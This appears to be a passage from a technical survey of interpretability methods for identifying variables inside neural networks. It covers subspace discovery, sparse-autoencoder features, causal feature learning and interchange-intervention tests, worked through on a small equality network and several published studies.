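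The separation was less clean in other versions of the experiment. When each group was inactive on 75% of inputs, features from different groups were not quite at right angles, because they rarely occurred together. When the network had only ten dimensions for four groups, two of the groups shared a subspace. Such overlap is a problem for a variable like the day of the week, which most text doesn't mention.

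To find the subspaces, the algorithm needs only a large set of activation vectors h from one layer. It rotates them with a matrix R and cuts the rotated coordinates into S blocks, each of which is a candidate subspace. For each vector n and each block s, it finds the other vector that is closest within that block alone. It then adjusts R to make these distances small:

minimise over R: (1/N) Σₛ Σₙ distance from (Rhₙ)ₛ to its nearest neighbour in block s

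Here N is the number of vectors, and (Rhₙ)ₛ is the part of the rotated vector that lies in block s. R may only rotate or reflect the space, so the algorithm cannot reduce the distances by shrinking the vectors.

Suppose a three-dimensional space has one group of three features in the horizontal plane and another group of two on the vertical axis. Each activation is a sum of at most one feature from each group. If one block is the horizontal plane, the activations projected onto it lie on three lines, and every point has close neighbours. If a block instead combines a horizontal direction with the vertical one, it mixes the two groups, so the points spread over a whole plane and are further from their neighbours.

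A second justification doesn't need exclusive features. *Total correlation* measures how strongly a set of quantities depend on one another. For the activations X₁ to X_S in the S blocks it is

C = H(X₁) + … + H(X_S) − H(X₁, …, X_S)

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a quantity is. Rotation leaves the last term unchanged, and small distances between neighbours indicate low entropy inside a block. Reducing these distances should therefore make the blocks more independent. The link is only approximate, because the standard estimate of entropy uses the logarithm of the distance, which Huang and Hahn left out after finding that it didn't help.

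The algorithm must also determine the number of subspaces. It begins with small blocks of equal size, 32 dimensions each in GPT-2-small. During training, it measures the mutual information between pairs of blocks, divides it by their combined number of dimensions, and merges pairs for which the result exceeds a threshold. It stops when no pair exceeds the threshold. In the small artificial networks, where the true groups were known, the final subspaces matched those groups almost perfectly in the simpler cases and closely in the larger ones.

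Nobody knows the true groups in GPT-2-small, so Huang and Hahn used two tasks for which earlier work had traced where the model holds certain pieces of information on the way to its answer. In one, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the other, it completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Huang and Hahn replaced the activations in one subspace at a time with those from a sentence in which one of these pieces of information was different, and measured how much the output changed. If the information has its own subspace, nearly all of the effect should come from that subspace.

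They measured the concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if every subspace has the same effect. If only one of S subspaces has any effect, it is (S − 1)/S, or 0.91 for 11 subspaces. They regard values above 0.6 as good. For comparison, they built subspaces from clusters of SAE features, using an adapted version of Engels and colleagues' method.

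| Information replaced | Layer | Nearest-neighbour subspaces | SAE clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 4 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Position of the repeated name | 6 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Position of the repeated name | 8 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| The repeated name | 8 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Starting year | 9 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The two methods score almost the same, with averages of 0.69 and 0.68. But one huge subspace that contains nearly everything would also score well, so Huang and Hahn computed the coefficient twice more, once with each effect divided by the subspace's number of dimensions and once with it divided by the subspace's variance. Averaged over all three versions, their method scored 0.71, the SAE clusters 0.56 and simpler baselines between 0.21 and 0.38. The gap between their method and the SAE clusters comes almost entirely from the two corrections. The SAE clusters also concentrated the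 information, but in subspaces that were large relative to their effect.

In some tests, one subspace had a much larger effect than any other. Replacing the previous token changed the output by 3.60 through one 64-dimensional subspace and by at most 0.03 through any other. Replacing the starting year lowered the probability of valid answers by 30 percentage points through one subspace and by at most 5 points through any other.

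The averages are probably somewhat optimistic, because Huang and Hahn tried 24 settings, which scored between 0.52 and 0.71, and reported the one that did best on these same five tests. They chose the best SAE clusters the same way from 13 settings. The score fell from 0.71 to 0.61 when they used activations from OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's own training data, instead of the more varied MiniPile. The number of subspaces is also uncertain, since two merging thresholds both averaged 0.71 but gave different numbers of subspaces, for example 12 and 14 at layer 8.

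To find out what a subspace holds, the researchers took its activation on one token and searched about 1.2 million recorded activations for similar ones in the same subspace. They then guessed the value from what the matching texts had in common. They describe the contents of the 11 subspaces at layer 4 as follows.

| Content | Number of subspaces |
|---|---|
| The current token or the last few tokens | 5 |
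| Repetition of a token | 1 |
| The previous token | 1 |
| Position in the text | 1 |
| Topic | 1 |
| Unclear | 2 |

Some of these subspaces look like variables. For example, the previous-token subspace held the previous token on nearly every input examined. Others fit the definition less well. Five subspaces hold slightly different versions of the local context, so the division does not give one subspace per variable. The repetition subspace groups rare tokens that have occurred before, but it holds the current token on other inputs, so its meaning depends on the input. Position is an ordered quantity, which is hard to see as a set of unrelated features of which one is active. Four of the 13 subspaces at layer 9 remained unclear.

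Huang and Hahn also applied the method to two larger models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. They gave each model a false statement, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and then asked which prize he won. Qwen answered "Literature", from the text, about 60% of the time, and otherwise "Physics", from memory. When the researchers replaced the activations in one 256-dimensional subspace with those from a version about an invented person, whom the model could not remember, Qwen followed the text every time. When they instead disrupted only the false statement, replacing the same subspace had no effect on how often the model answered from memory. A different subspace mattered for following the text. The researchers interpret these results cautiously, because the detailed mechanism in these models is unknown and the subspaces could carry something else needed to answer from the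 text or from memory, such as the name itself.

The method has three limits when used to find variables. First, it produces subspaces but no value maps, so someone still has to work out which activations count as the same value. Second, the blocks begin with at least 32 dimensions, so a variable with few values will probably share its subspace with other information, and a two-dimensional circle of weekdays could easily be hidden in a larger block. Third, the method separates only variables that are nearly independent. A city's country and continent are two variables, but they depend on each other so strongly that Huang and Hahn expect the algorithm to merge them.

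Subspaces do have one clear advantage over single features. To change the previous token from John to Mary with SAE features, a researcher has to turn the John feature off and the Mary feature on, and the SAE does not show which features belong together. Turning on only the Mary feature leaves activations that represent both John and Mary as the previous token. Replacing the activations in the whole subspace avoids this contradiction.

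### Splitting, absorption and unstable features

A variable built from SAE features also inherits the SAE's faults. One fault is *splitting*. A broad feature in a small SAE often becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. For instance, a small SAE might have one Monday feature, while a larger one has a feature for Monday in dates and another for Monday in news reports. If each feature counts as a value, the day-of-the-week variable has more than seven values. If the two Monday features sometimes fire together, those values are also not mutually exclusive, even though the network may hold a single value. A researcher who notices the split can fix this by having the value map send both features to "Monday".

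*Absorption* breaks the other condition. A general feature stops firing on inputs where a more specific one fires instead, as when the dog feature does not fire on labradors. For days of the week, a feature for a particular holiday might fire in place of the Monday feature. If the holiday feature is outside the cluster, the input has no value or is wrongly counted as "no day". Absorption therefore increases the number of inputs on which no feature in the cluster fires. Measuring overlap does not detect this, because absorption can only reduce the number of features that fire together, and a researcher who measures only overlap may even mistake it for an improvement.

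SAEs are also unstable. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) cites earlier findings that SAEs differing only in their random starting numbers learn different features. The values of a variable that depends on one particular SAE may therefore be due to chance. Peng and colleagues argue, however, that the disagreement is compatible with a fixed set of underlying features, which they call atoms.

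Their theory assumes that a model's representation of every input is exactly a sum of a few atoms out of a very large number:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Each atom a is a direction, and each z is the amount of that atom in the input x. At most K of these amounts are nonzero for any input. Peng and colleagues prove that this description is essentially unique if the inputs are varied enough. Any shorter list of directions that still describes every input exactly must use at least 2K directions on some inputs.

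Real SAEs have fewer features than there are atoms and reconstruct activations only approximately. The theory predicts that such an SAE, given suitable sparsity, finds the most common atoms in its training data, and that larger SAEs add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues illustrate the reason with somebody who sees a tree by a pavement every day and has room for only a few words. A single word for "tree and pavement" would save space but make a tree by itself awkward to describe. Two separate words are better as soon as the two sometimes occur apart.

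They tested the theory on SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features:

- About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every one of five larger SAEs trained on the same data.
- SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the figure was mostly 0% and at most 15%.
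- In three hierarchies, including places and species, SAEs with about 65,000 or 131,000 features recovered the most features at every level. In some cases a general feature disappeared as the SAE grew and came back when it grew further.

The last result probably differs from Dorrell's proof about dogs and labradors because the two analyses assume different kinds of sparsity. Dorrell penalizes the total size of the SAE's activations, so silencing the dog feature on labradors lowers the penalty. Peng and colleagues limit only how many features may fire at once, so both features can fire on labradors without any added penalty if the limit is high enough.

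If the theory is right, larger SAEs with suitable sparsity should show less absorption. This would reduce silence but raise overlap, because "dog" and "labrador" would both fire on the same input. A cluster that contained both would not be exclusive, and a researcher would have to separate the levels of the hierarchy before treating either as a variable. The tests covered only two models, both of which turn a text into one vector for purposes such as search, and these may differ from the inner layers of a model that writes text. About 30% of the features in the smaller SAEs had no match in at least one of the larger ones, so a variable could well exist in only one dictionary.

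### Chance baselines

A clustering algorithm produces clusters from any data, even noise, and people are good at seeing a theme in a list. Clusters therefore need to be compared with what chance would produce. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) made this comparison for the neurons of OpenCoder-1.5B, a model that writes code.

Wilam studied 169 elements of the programming language Python, such as the `for` loop and the function `len`. For each element, he generated prompts that use it and prompts in which the same word appears in another role, for example inside a comment. He then selected the 5% of the model's neurons (7,373) whose activations rose most in the first kind of prompt compared with the second. He clustered the elements, rather than the neurons, by how much their sets of neurons overlapped.

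Wilam next checked the clusters against known categories. The *purity* of a cluster is the share of its members that belong to one category. High purity can arise by chance, especially for a large category. Exceptions, the names Python uses for errors, make up 41% of the elements, so even a random cluster would contain many of them. Wilam therefore kept the clusters fixed, shuffled the category labels among the elements 1,000 times, and recomputed the purity each time. If a cluster reflects a real category, its purity should be higher with the true labels than with nearly all of the shuffled ones.

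| Category | Elements | Share of all 169 | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | 69 | 41% | 1.00 |
| Built-in functions | 43 | 25% | 0.86 |
| Built-in types | 26 | 15% | 0.73 |
| Warnings | 12 | 7% | 1.00 |
| Comprehensions | 4 | 2% | 1.00 |

Shuffled labels did as well as the real ones less than 0.1% of the time for every category except comprehensions (a compact way of writing loops), where they did so 0.4% of the time. Other divisions failed the test, including Python's basic grammatical division between statements and expressions. Without the test, a reader who knows the grammar might well have read that division into the clusters.

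The test can confirm only categories that somebody has already named, and it compares the clusters with random labels, not with a random network. Wilam adds a baseline by repeating the reading on an untrained copy of the model. Two random sets of 5% of the neurons would share about 5% of their members by chance. In the untrained copy, two separately generated batches of prompts for the same element picked out sets that shared about 28%, compared with 84% at the first checkpoint after training began. The architecture and the prompts alone can therefore make groups of neurons look repeatable if their overlap is compared only with 5%.

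## Grouping units by their role in later computation

The first layer of the equality network fits two readings of the cell {H1, H2}, one with three values and one with two. The weights that lead out of the cell decide between them. H1 and H2 have identical outgoing weights, so if a second-layer unit multiplies H1 by w, it also multiplies H2 by w. From the cell it therefore receives

wH1 + wH2 = w(H1 + H2)

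Later layers depend on the cell only through the sum H1 + H2.

| State (H1, H2) | Sum | Value |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | same |
| (1, 0) | 1 | different |
| (0, 1) | 1 | different |

Replacing the state (1, 0) with (0, 1) would change nothing after the first layer. Later layers don't use the first layer's distinction between "first larger" and "second larger", which supports the two-valued reading. More generally, two units, or two states of a cell, belong together when they have the same effect on later layers. Two units can belong together even if they are never active on the same input, as is the case for H1 and H2.

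By this criterion, the rule "H1 equals H2" may be wrong for the state (1, 1), which occurs only when a researcher sets the units by hand. Under the rule, this state counts as "same", but later layers would receive a sum of 2 instead of 0 and might respond differently.

Identical outgoing weights also merge less when the inputs are continuous. If x1 and x2 can be any numbers between 0 and 1, H1 + H2 equals |x1 − x2|, so later layers receive the size of the difference but not which number is larger. The cell has two values only if later computation depends only on whether the difference is zero.

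### Same effect or same prediction

A general rule for merging states by their effects comes from causal feature learning, a method for building variables out of many small measurements, such as the pixels of an image. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, apply it to images that influence some behaviour T. Two images i and j belong to the same class if

P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | man(I = j))

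Here man(I = i) means changing the pixels to image i and leaving the rest of the world as it was. The *visual cause* of T is a new variable whose values are the classes. Chalupka and colleagues stress that the pixels make up this variable rather than cause it, just as atoms make up a table. The activations of a cell make up its value in the same way.

A weaker rule merges images that merely predict the same behaviour:

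P(T | I = i) = P(T | I = j)

An example from the same work shows that the two rules can disagree. Two hidden coin tosses determine an image, which contains a vertical bar if the first coin lands heads and a horizontal bar if the second does. T is more likely if the first coin lands heads, and also if the image contains a horizontal bar. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of T is 0.1, plus 0.3 for heads on the first coin and 0.4 for a horizontal bar.

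| Bars in the image | Probability of T when the image occurs naturally | Probability of T when somebody produces the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Vertical | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.65 |

A vertical bar predicts T because the first coin influences both. Drawing a vertical bar into the image does not change the coin, so it has no effect on T. Images fall into four classes when grouped by their prediction of T, but only two when grouped by their effect on T. The visual cause is whether the image contains a horizontal bar.

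In this example, merging some of the predictive classes produces the causal ones. According to the Causal Coarsening Theorem of Chalupka and colleagues, this is nearly always possible, except when there is an exact numerical coincidence. If both additions were 0.4, an image with only a vertical bar and one with only a horizontal bar would both predict T with probability 0.5, although their effects differ. *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020) describes the theorem as the method's main formal achievement because it greatly reduces the need for experiments. A researcher can first use recordings alone to sort the states by what they predict, and then intervene on one example from each class.

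In a neural network, the input corresponds to the hidden coin because it determines the activations of the cell and of everything else. A unit that responds to the right property of the input can therefore predict the network's answer very well, even if all its outgoing weights are zero. Changing such a unit has no effect, so the causal rule gives it only one value, whereas the predictive rule would give it several.

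The causal rule needs an adjustment before it works on the equality network. Suppose we set {H1, H2} to some state, run all 16 inputs and count how often the answer is "yes". With the state (0, 0), the answer is "yes" whenever the second pair is equal, which is half the time. With (1, 0), it is "yes" whenever the second pair is different, which is also half the time. Every state gives a probability of 0.5, so the formula would merge them all, even though (0, 0) and (1, 0) have opposite effects. We can avoid this by merging two states only if they have the same effect for each state of the other units. The rule then merges (1, 0) with (0, 1) and keeps (0, 0) separate.

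The result also depends on the cell's size and the target. If all four first-layer units form one cell and the target is the final answer, the rule merges the cell's nine reachable states into two, "yes" and "no". These two states describe the network's answer but not the intermediate steps that produce it. Recovering those steps requires smaller cells or a target closer to them, such as the activations of the next layer.

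Trained networks rarely contain two states with exactly equal effects, so in practice one has to merge states with similar effects. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) assumes that the new variables have finitely many values, which allows a clustering algorithm to find them. This assumption would require dividing a quantity like |x1 − x2| into ranges, which the network itself might not do.

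### Learning the groups from causal connections

Causal feature learning as described so far starts from a known target, such as a behaviour. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn an entire high-level model without a known target. They aim at networks for tasks such as protein folding, which no expert understands well enough to propose a model for testing.

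Their method describes the direct causal connections between units with a table A, in which the entry for units i and j is 1 if i influences j and 0 otherwise. It assumes that every influence passes through one of a few hidden *factors*. A factor has parents, which are the units that determine its value, and children, which are the units that its value helps to determine. Two further tables record these links:

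A = Q ◇ Rᵀ

Q shows which units feed each factor, and R shows which units each factor feeds. ◇ is Boolean multiplication, which uses "and" in place of multiplication and "or" in place of addition. Unit i influences unit j if i feeds at least one factor k that feeds j.

Take three earlier units, a, b and c, and three later ones, d, e and f. One factor has the parents a and b and the children d and e. Another has the parents b and c and the children e and f. Together they produce these connections:

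| | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A researcher sees only this table and wants to recover the factors. Without further assumptions, several sets of factors usually fit the same table. For example, she could split a factor in two without changing any connection between units. Saulus and colleagues therefore assume that every factor has *anchors*, which are at least one parent that feeds no other factor and at least one child that no other factor feeds. Here a and d are the anchors of one factor, and c and f are the anchors of the other.

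Anchors are easy to find in the table. An anchor's row matches the children of its factor, so no other non-empty row is a strict subset of it. Rows a and c pass this test, but row b fails because it contains both of them. Columns d and f pass the same test. Row a then gives the first factor's children, d and e, and column d gives its parents, a and b. Saulus and colleagues prove that the factorisation is unique under the anchor assumption, apart from the order of the factors.

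Units b and e belong to both factors. The strict alignments of *Causal Abstraction* don't allow cells to overlap, so they would require every unit to be an anchor. Allowing overlap suits polysemantic neurons much better.

Saulus and colleagues also prove that if a system has this structure, the model made of factors is a causal abstraction of the model made of units. Fixing a unit's activation changes the factors as the high-level model predicts. A factor's values remain partly arbitrary, because any one-to-one relabelling of them fits the same activations. If each factor is a weighted sum of its parents plus a constant, only its scale and starting point are arbitrary. For the sum H1 + H2, no data could show whether 1 should stand for "different" or, with the scale reversed, for "same".

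In practice the researcher doesn't know the table A, so the algorithm estimates it by fitting a model that predicts later units through the factors. It uses recorded activations and runs in which somebody has overwritten a unit. In the fitted model, a factor's parents must come from earlier layers than its children, each factor must have anchors, and the total number of links must stay small. The researcher chooses the number of factors, and the theory assumes this number is correct.

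Saulus and colleagues tested the algorithm on artificial systems with 16 to 128 units and three to eight factors, built to contain anchors. Where theory allows recovery up to scale, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones, but random mixtures of the true factors also scored between 0.64 and 0.70. Over six of the settings, the learned factors scored between 0.73 and 0.93, so their advantage over random mixtures was sometimes small. When the relations in both directions were nonlinear, the correlation fell to 0.63, although a measure that also detects curved relations stayed at 0.70 to 0.79.

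The researchers then trained five small networks, each with three hidden layers of 32 neurons, to decide whether a number below one million is divisible by 6. A person would check whether the number is even and whether its digits add up to a multiple of 3. The algorithm received 200,000 ordinary recordings and 48,000 from runs in which the researchers replaced one neuron's value with another drawn from its usual range. The figures below compare each concept with the learned factor that matches it best, averaged over the five networks. The dependence score also captures nonlinear relations.

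| Concept | Dependence | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Divisible by 6 (the answer) | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Sum of the digits | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Divisible by 5 (irrelevant) | 0.14 | 0.06 |

The evidence for a factor that tracks evenness is good. The other results are weaker than they look, because the concepts are related. Every multiple of 6 is even, so a factor that perfectly tracked only evenness would have a correlation of 0.45 with the answer, more than the measured 0.37. The dependence on divisibility by 3 could also come from a factor that partly tracks the answer. The sum of the digits, the intermediate step a person would use, scores about the same as the irrelevant concept.

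Saulus and colleagues find the results hard to interpret because a poor match might mean that the algorithm failed, or that the network uses another method, perhaps one that works only up to a million. They have not yet tested whether changing a learned factor predictably changes a network's answers.

In networks like these, every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer, so the connections alone define no groups smaller than a layer. Any smaller groups the algorithm finds must come from the fitted model and its constraints, and the proof of uniqueness does not cover them. The equality network could have the same problem. H1, H2, H3 and H4 have identical rows in the table of connections if every second-layer unit takes input from both pairs, so they would all be put into one factor. The sizes of the weights distinguish the pairs, but the table records only whether a connection exists.

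### Neuron clusters in a permutation network

In an earlier study, *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) used the weights themselves and found unusually clean groups. They trained a network with 128 hidden neurons to combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. The network receives two permutations, a and b, from the 120 permutations of five objects, and must output the permutation ab that has the same result as applying both.

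Mathematicians can represent each permutation by a matrix so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the permutations. The simplest useful representation, called the *sign* representation, uses a single number, which is +1 if the permutation takes an even number of swaps to produce and −1 if it takes an odd number. The *standard* representation uses 4 × 4 matrices and gives every permutation its own matrix. Chughtai and colleagues claim that the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them in its hidden layer, and gives each candidate answer a score that is highest when the candidate matches the product.

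Seven of the hidden neurons respond only to the sign, 119 respond only to the standard matrices, and two are always off. Sorting the neurons by their inputs or by their outputs gives the same groups. The outgoing weights also match this grouping. For the sign neurons, 99.9% of the variation in these weights lies in the sign's directions, and for the standard neurons, 93.4% lies in the standard matrices' directions.

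The seven sign neurons carry the sign of ab, a variable much like the one in the equality task. It is +1 if a and b have the same sign and −1 if their signs differ.

Chughtai and colleagues checked what the groups contribute by removing directions from the hidden activations and measuring the loss, which is higher when the network gives the right answer less probability. The loss is normally about 0.000002, compared with 4.8 for random guessing.

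| Directions removed | Loss |
|---|---|
| Standard matrix of ab | 7.55 |
| Sign of ab | 0.0009 |
| Matrices of a and b separately | No change |

Removing the standard matrix of ab makes the network do worse than guessing. Removing the sign of ab multiplies the loss by several hundred, but the network still answers almost perfectly. The sign is therefore a clear variable with a minor role, which makes sense because the standard matrix already identifies the permutation and so determines its sign. These tests removed directions within the activations rather than whole groups of neurons, so they give more direct evidence about which content matters than about which neurons matter.

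The tests also show why activity alone can mislead. The separate matrices of a and b account for about 77% of the variation in the standard neurons' activations, while the matrix of ab accounts for only 11%. An algorithm that searched for the largest patterns in the activations would mostly find content that the output layer does not use.

Groups found in one network may not occur in another. When Chughtai and colleagues trained the same network from 50 random starting points, it usually learned the sign and standard representations, but some runs learned different or additional representations. A researcher would have to identify the groups again in every trained network.

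### Calendar circles and base-10 addition

It is harder to test in language models whether a visible pattern plays a part in later computation. Engels and colleagues found that the days of the week and the months lie on circles in the models' activations. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested how Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August". They concluded that the model first adds ordinary numbers, 6 + 8 = 14, and then converts 14 into February, rather than moving six steps around the circle of months.

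They located the step by swapping activations in small subspaces between questions. Just before the MLP in layer 18, a swap at the last token could replace the starting month or the number of months separately, and it had the predicted effect in more than 95% of cases. Just after this MLP, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and the result of the addition became available instead. The same pattern appeared for weekdays, hours and plain addition. But at the last token, they could not reliably find the circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model had combined its inputs.

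The most direct evidence comes from swapping activations between different kinds of question. When Feucht and colleagues took the activations for "6+8=" and put them into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". At layer 18, such swaps gave the predicted month about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without intervention. In the other direction, activations from "six months after August" made an addition prompt produce 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. If answers with an extra hundred are counted as correct, these swaps produced the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases.

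The sums 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but after the swap they always led to different numbers. A calculation on a circle of twelve months would already have merged them. When the model answered a month question wrongly, as with "twenty months after October", the swap still revealed the right sum in 63% of cases, so the addition had worked and the conversion to a month had apparently failed.

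The number of values this variable has depends on the target. If the target is only the month the model finally names, 3 and 15 have the same effect, so merging sums by effect leaves twelve values. If the target also includes what the model writes after an addition prompt, 3 and 15 have different effects and must stay separate. A proposal for the variable should therefore specify which later computations it covers.

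Circles do play a part in the addition, but their periods fit base 10 instead of the calendar. Feucht and colleagues found that the model represents a sum by its positions on several circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The number 14 has the same position as 4 and 24 on the circle with period 10, and the same position as every other even number on the circle with period 2. The researchers found these circles using only addition prompts, but moving the activations along them also changed the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours as predicted. They had to make the change ten times larger than the model's own values, which they take as a sign that later layers may not use these circles alone.

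To find the neurons responsible, they looked in layer 18 for those whose outgoing weights point strongly into the subspace that holds the sum. They found 28, about 0.2% of the MLP. Switching these off reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, whereas switching off all the other neurons in the MLP reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons divide into separate groups by period, which is the regular interval at which they are active as the sum increases. Each group writes to the circle with the same period.

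The group with period 2 contains two neurons and resembles H1 and H2. One neuron is active when an even and an odd number are added, giving an odd sum, and the other only when two even numbers are added, giving an even sum. Their outgoing weights point in almost the same direction within the relevant subspace (the cosine is 0.997), so later layers receive little more than a weighted sum of the two activations. But the "even" neuron's activations are always negative, so the two neurons move this weighted sum in opposite directions. The pair's outgoing weights therefore preserve the difference between the two neurons, unlike those of H1 and H2, which erase the difference between those units. Switching off both neurons shifted probability from the right answer to neighbouring answers, which have the wrong parity.

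Despite these findings, the calendar circles are still of some use, because the model represents the starting month on a circle at the token where the month appears and the answer on a circle in the late layers. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, and they did not investigate how the later layers convert 14 into February.

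## Testing a proposed variable by swapping activations

Feucht and colleagues found where Llama-3.1-8B adds by moving activations from one question into another and checking whether the answer changed as they expected. This test requires a high-level model that predicts the result of every swap. The equality network is small enough to work through the whole test by hand.

### How the equality network reaches its answer

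The later layers receive only two sums from the first layer:

d1 = H1 + H2

d2 = H3 + H4

Each sum is 0 if the two inputs in its pair are equal and 1 if they differ. Two units in the second layer compute ReLU(d1 − d2) and ReLU(d2 − d1), and two more pass on d1 and d2 unchanged. The output unit adds the first two numbers, which gives |d1 − d2|, and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

Y = ReLU(|d1 − d2| − 0.99(d1 + d2))

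The network answers "yes" if Y is at most 0, and "no" otherwise.

| d1 | d2 | Before the last ReLU | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | yes |

Geiger and colleagues print the two weights as +0.99, which appears to be a misprint. With a plus sign, Y would be 1.98 when both pairs differ, and the network would wrongly output "no". *Causal Abstraction* includes the minus sign in its formula for a larger version of the network.

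### Swapping a cell between two inputs

The high-level model for this task has two variables between the inputs and the answer:

B1 = "same" if x1 = x2, otherwise "different"

B2 = "same" if x3 = x4, otherwise "different"

answer = "yes" if B1 = B2, otherwise "no"

An *alignment* connects this model to the network by giving each variable a cell and a value map.

| Variable | Cell | Value map |
|---|---|---|
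| Each input | The matching input unit | The number itself |
| B1 | {H1, H2} | "same" if H1 = H2, otherwise "different" |
| B2 | {H3, H4} | "same" if H3 = H4, otherwise "different" |
| Answer | {Y} | "yes" if Y ≤ 0, otherwise "no" |

The four second-layer units belong to no variable, so they go into the leftover cell.

An *interchange intervention* tests the alignment with two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on the source and records the activations of one cell. She then runs the network on the base, but replaces that cell's activations with the recorded ones before computing the later layers. She also runs the high-level model on the base, with the corresponding variable set to the value it has on the source, and compares the two outputs.

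On the base (1, 0, 0, 0), the first pair differs and the second is equal, so Y is 0.01 and the answer is "no". On the source (0, 0, 0, 0), the state of {H1, H2} is (0, 0). Putting this state into the base run changes d1 from 1 to 0, so Y becomes 0 and the answer becomes "yes". In the high-level model, B1 changes to "same", which matches B2, so the answer is also "yes".

Suppose somebody proposes H1 alone as the cell for B1. With the same base and the source (0, 1, 0, 0), the two values in the first pair differ from each other in both inputs, so the high-level model predicts that the swap won't change the answer. But H1 is 1 on the base and 0 on the source, while H2 is 0 on the base. After the swap, H1 and H2 are both 0, and the network answers "yes" instead of "no". The later layers therefore don't use H1 alone as the variable.

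The researcher didn't need to interpret the cell's state to run this test, because the high-level model gives the value of B1 on the source and the activations come from the network. She can therefore run the same test on a cell with thousands of units whose states she can't interpret.

### The consistency condition

There are two ways to work out what a swap does. One is to intervene on the network, let it finish, and translate the result into the terms of the high-level model. The other is to translate the intervention first and let the high-level model finish. The *consistency condition* requires both to give the same result:

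τ(run(network, i)) = run(model, ω(i))

Here, i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the high-level model, and τ applies all the value maps at once. In the first swap above, i sets (H1, H2) to (0, 0) and ω(i) sets B1 to "same". Both sides of the equation then give B1 = "same", B2 = "same" and the answer "yes".

The condition alone is too permissive because it does not restrict how τ and ω are built. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2019) shows by example that very different models can satisfy an earlier version of the condition. *Constructive abstraction* requires the high-level model to come from sorting the units into cells and giving each cell a value map. The condition must then hold for every intervention that overwrites one or more whole cells with states that have a value. This includes taking B1 from one source and B2 from another,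 as well as swapping only one of them.

Swaps from two sources show why the cells must not overlap. In the high-level model, B1 and B2 are separate, so the order in which we set them doesn't matter. Suppose that H3 belonged to both cells, with {H1, H2, H3} for B1 and {H3, H4} for B2. We take B1 from (0, 0, 1, 0) and B2 from (0, 0, 0, 0). Both variables should be "same", so the answer should be "yes". H3 is 1 on the first source and 0 on the second. If we overwrite the cell for B2 last, H3 ends up at 0 and the network answers "yes". If we overwrite the cell for B1 last, H3 ends up at 1 and the network answers "no", because the intervention on B1 has also changed B2.

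When neurons are polysemantic, researchers often assign variables to orthogonal directions in activation space instead of to separate sets of neurons. Two variables can then involve the same neurons without overlapping.

The small network has only 16 possible inputs, so we can check every case. There are 256 pairs of base and source for each cell, and 4,096 combinations of a base with two sources. All of them satisfy the condition. The larger version in *Causal Abstraction* compares three shapes, which gives 81 possible inputs and 531,441 combinations with two sources. The accompanying code confirms that the network and the high-level model agree in every case.

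### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks seldom satisfy the condition exactly, so researchers report how often it holds for the output. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is

IIA = swaps where the network gives the predicted answer / all swaps tested

A network can solve its task perfectly and still have a low IIA, as a blog post from the Stanford AI Lab stresses. IIA tests whether a particular cell has the effect that a particular variable should have, which correct answers alone don't show.

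To interpret an IIA, we need to know what a wrong alignment would score. The figures below come from swapping four cells in the equality network as candidates for B1, over all 256 pairs. In half of the pairs, B1 differs between the base and the source, so a correct swap should change the base's answer.

| Cell swapped | All pairs | Answer should change | Answer should stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| {H1, H2} | 100% | 100% | 100% |
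| {H1} | 69% | 50% | 88% |
| All four first-layer units | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A unit that affects nothing | 50% | 0% | 100% |

A unit that affects nothing scores 50% because the network keeps the base's answer, which is the predicted answer in half of the pairs. Swapping the whole first layer also scores 50%, because it replaces the base's answer with the source's, which is also right half the time. An IIA of 69% is therefore only 19 points above what either of these swaps scores. The separate columns are more informative than the total because they distinguish a cell with no effect from one with too much.

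The chance level is not always 50%. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, describe a network that decides whether two inputs are both true. It has two hidden units:

H1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2

H2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

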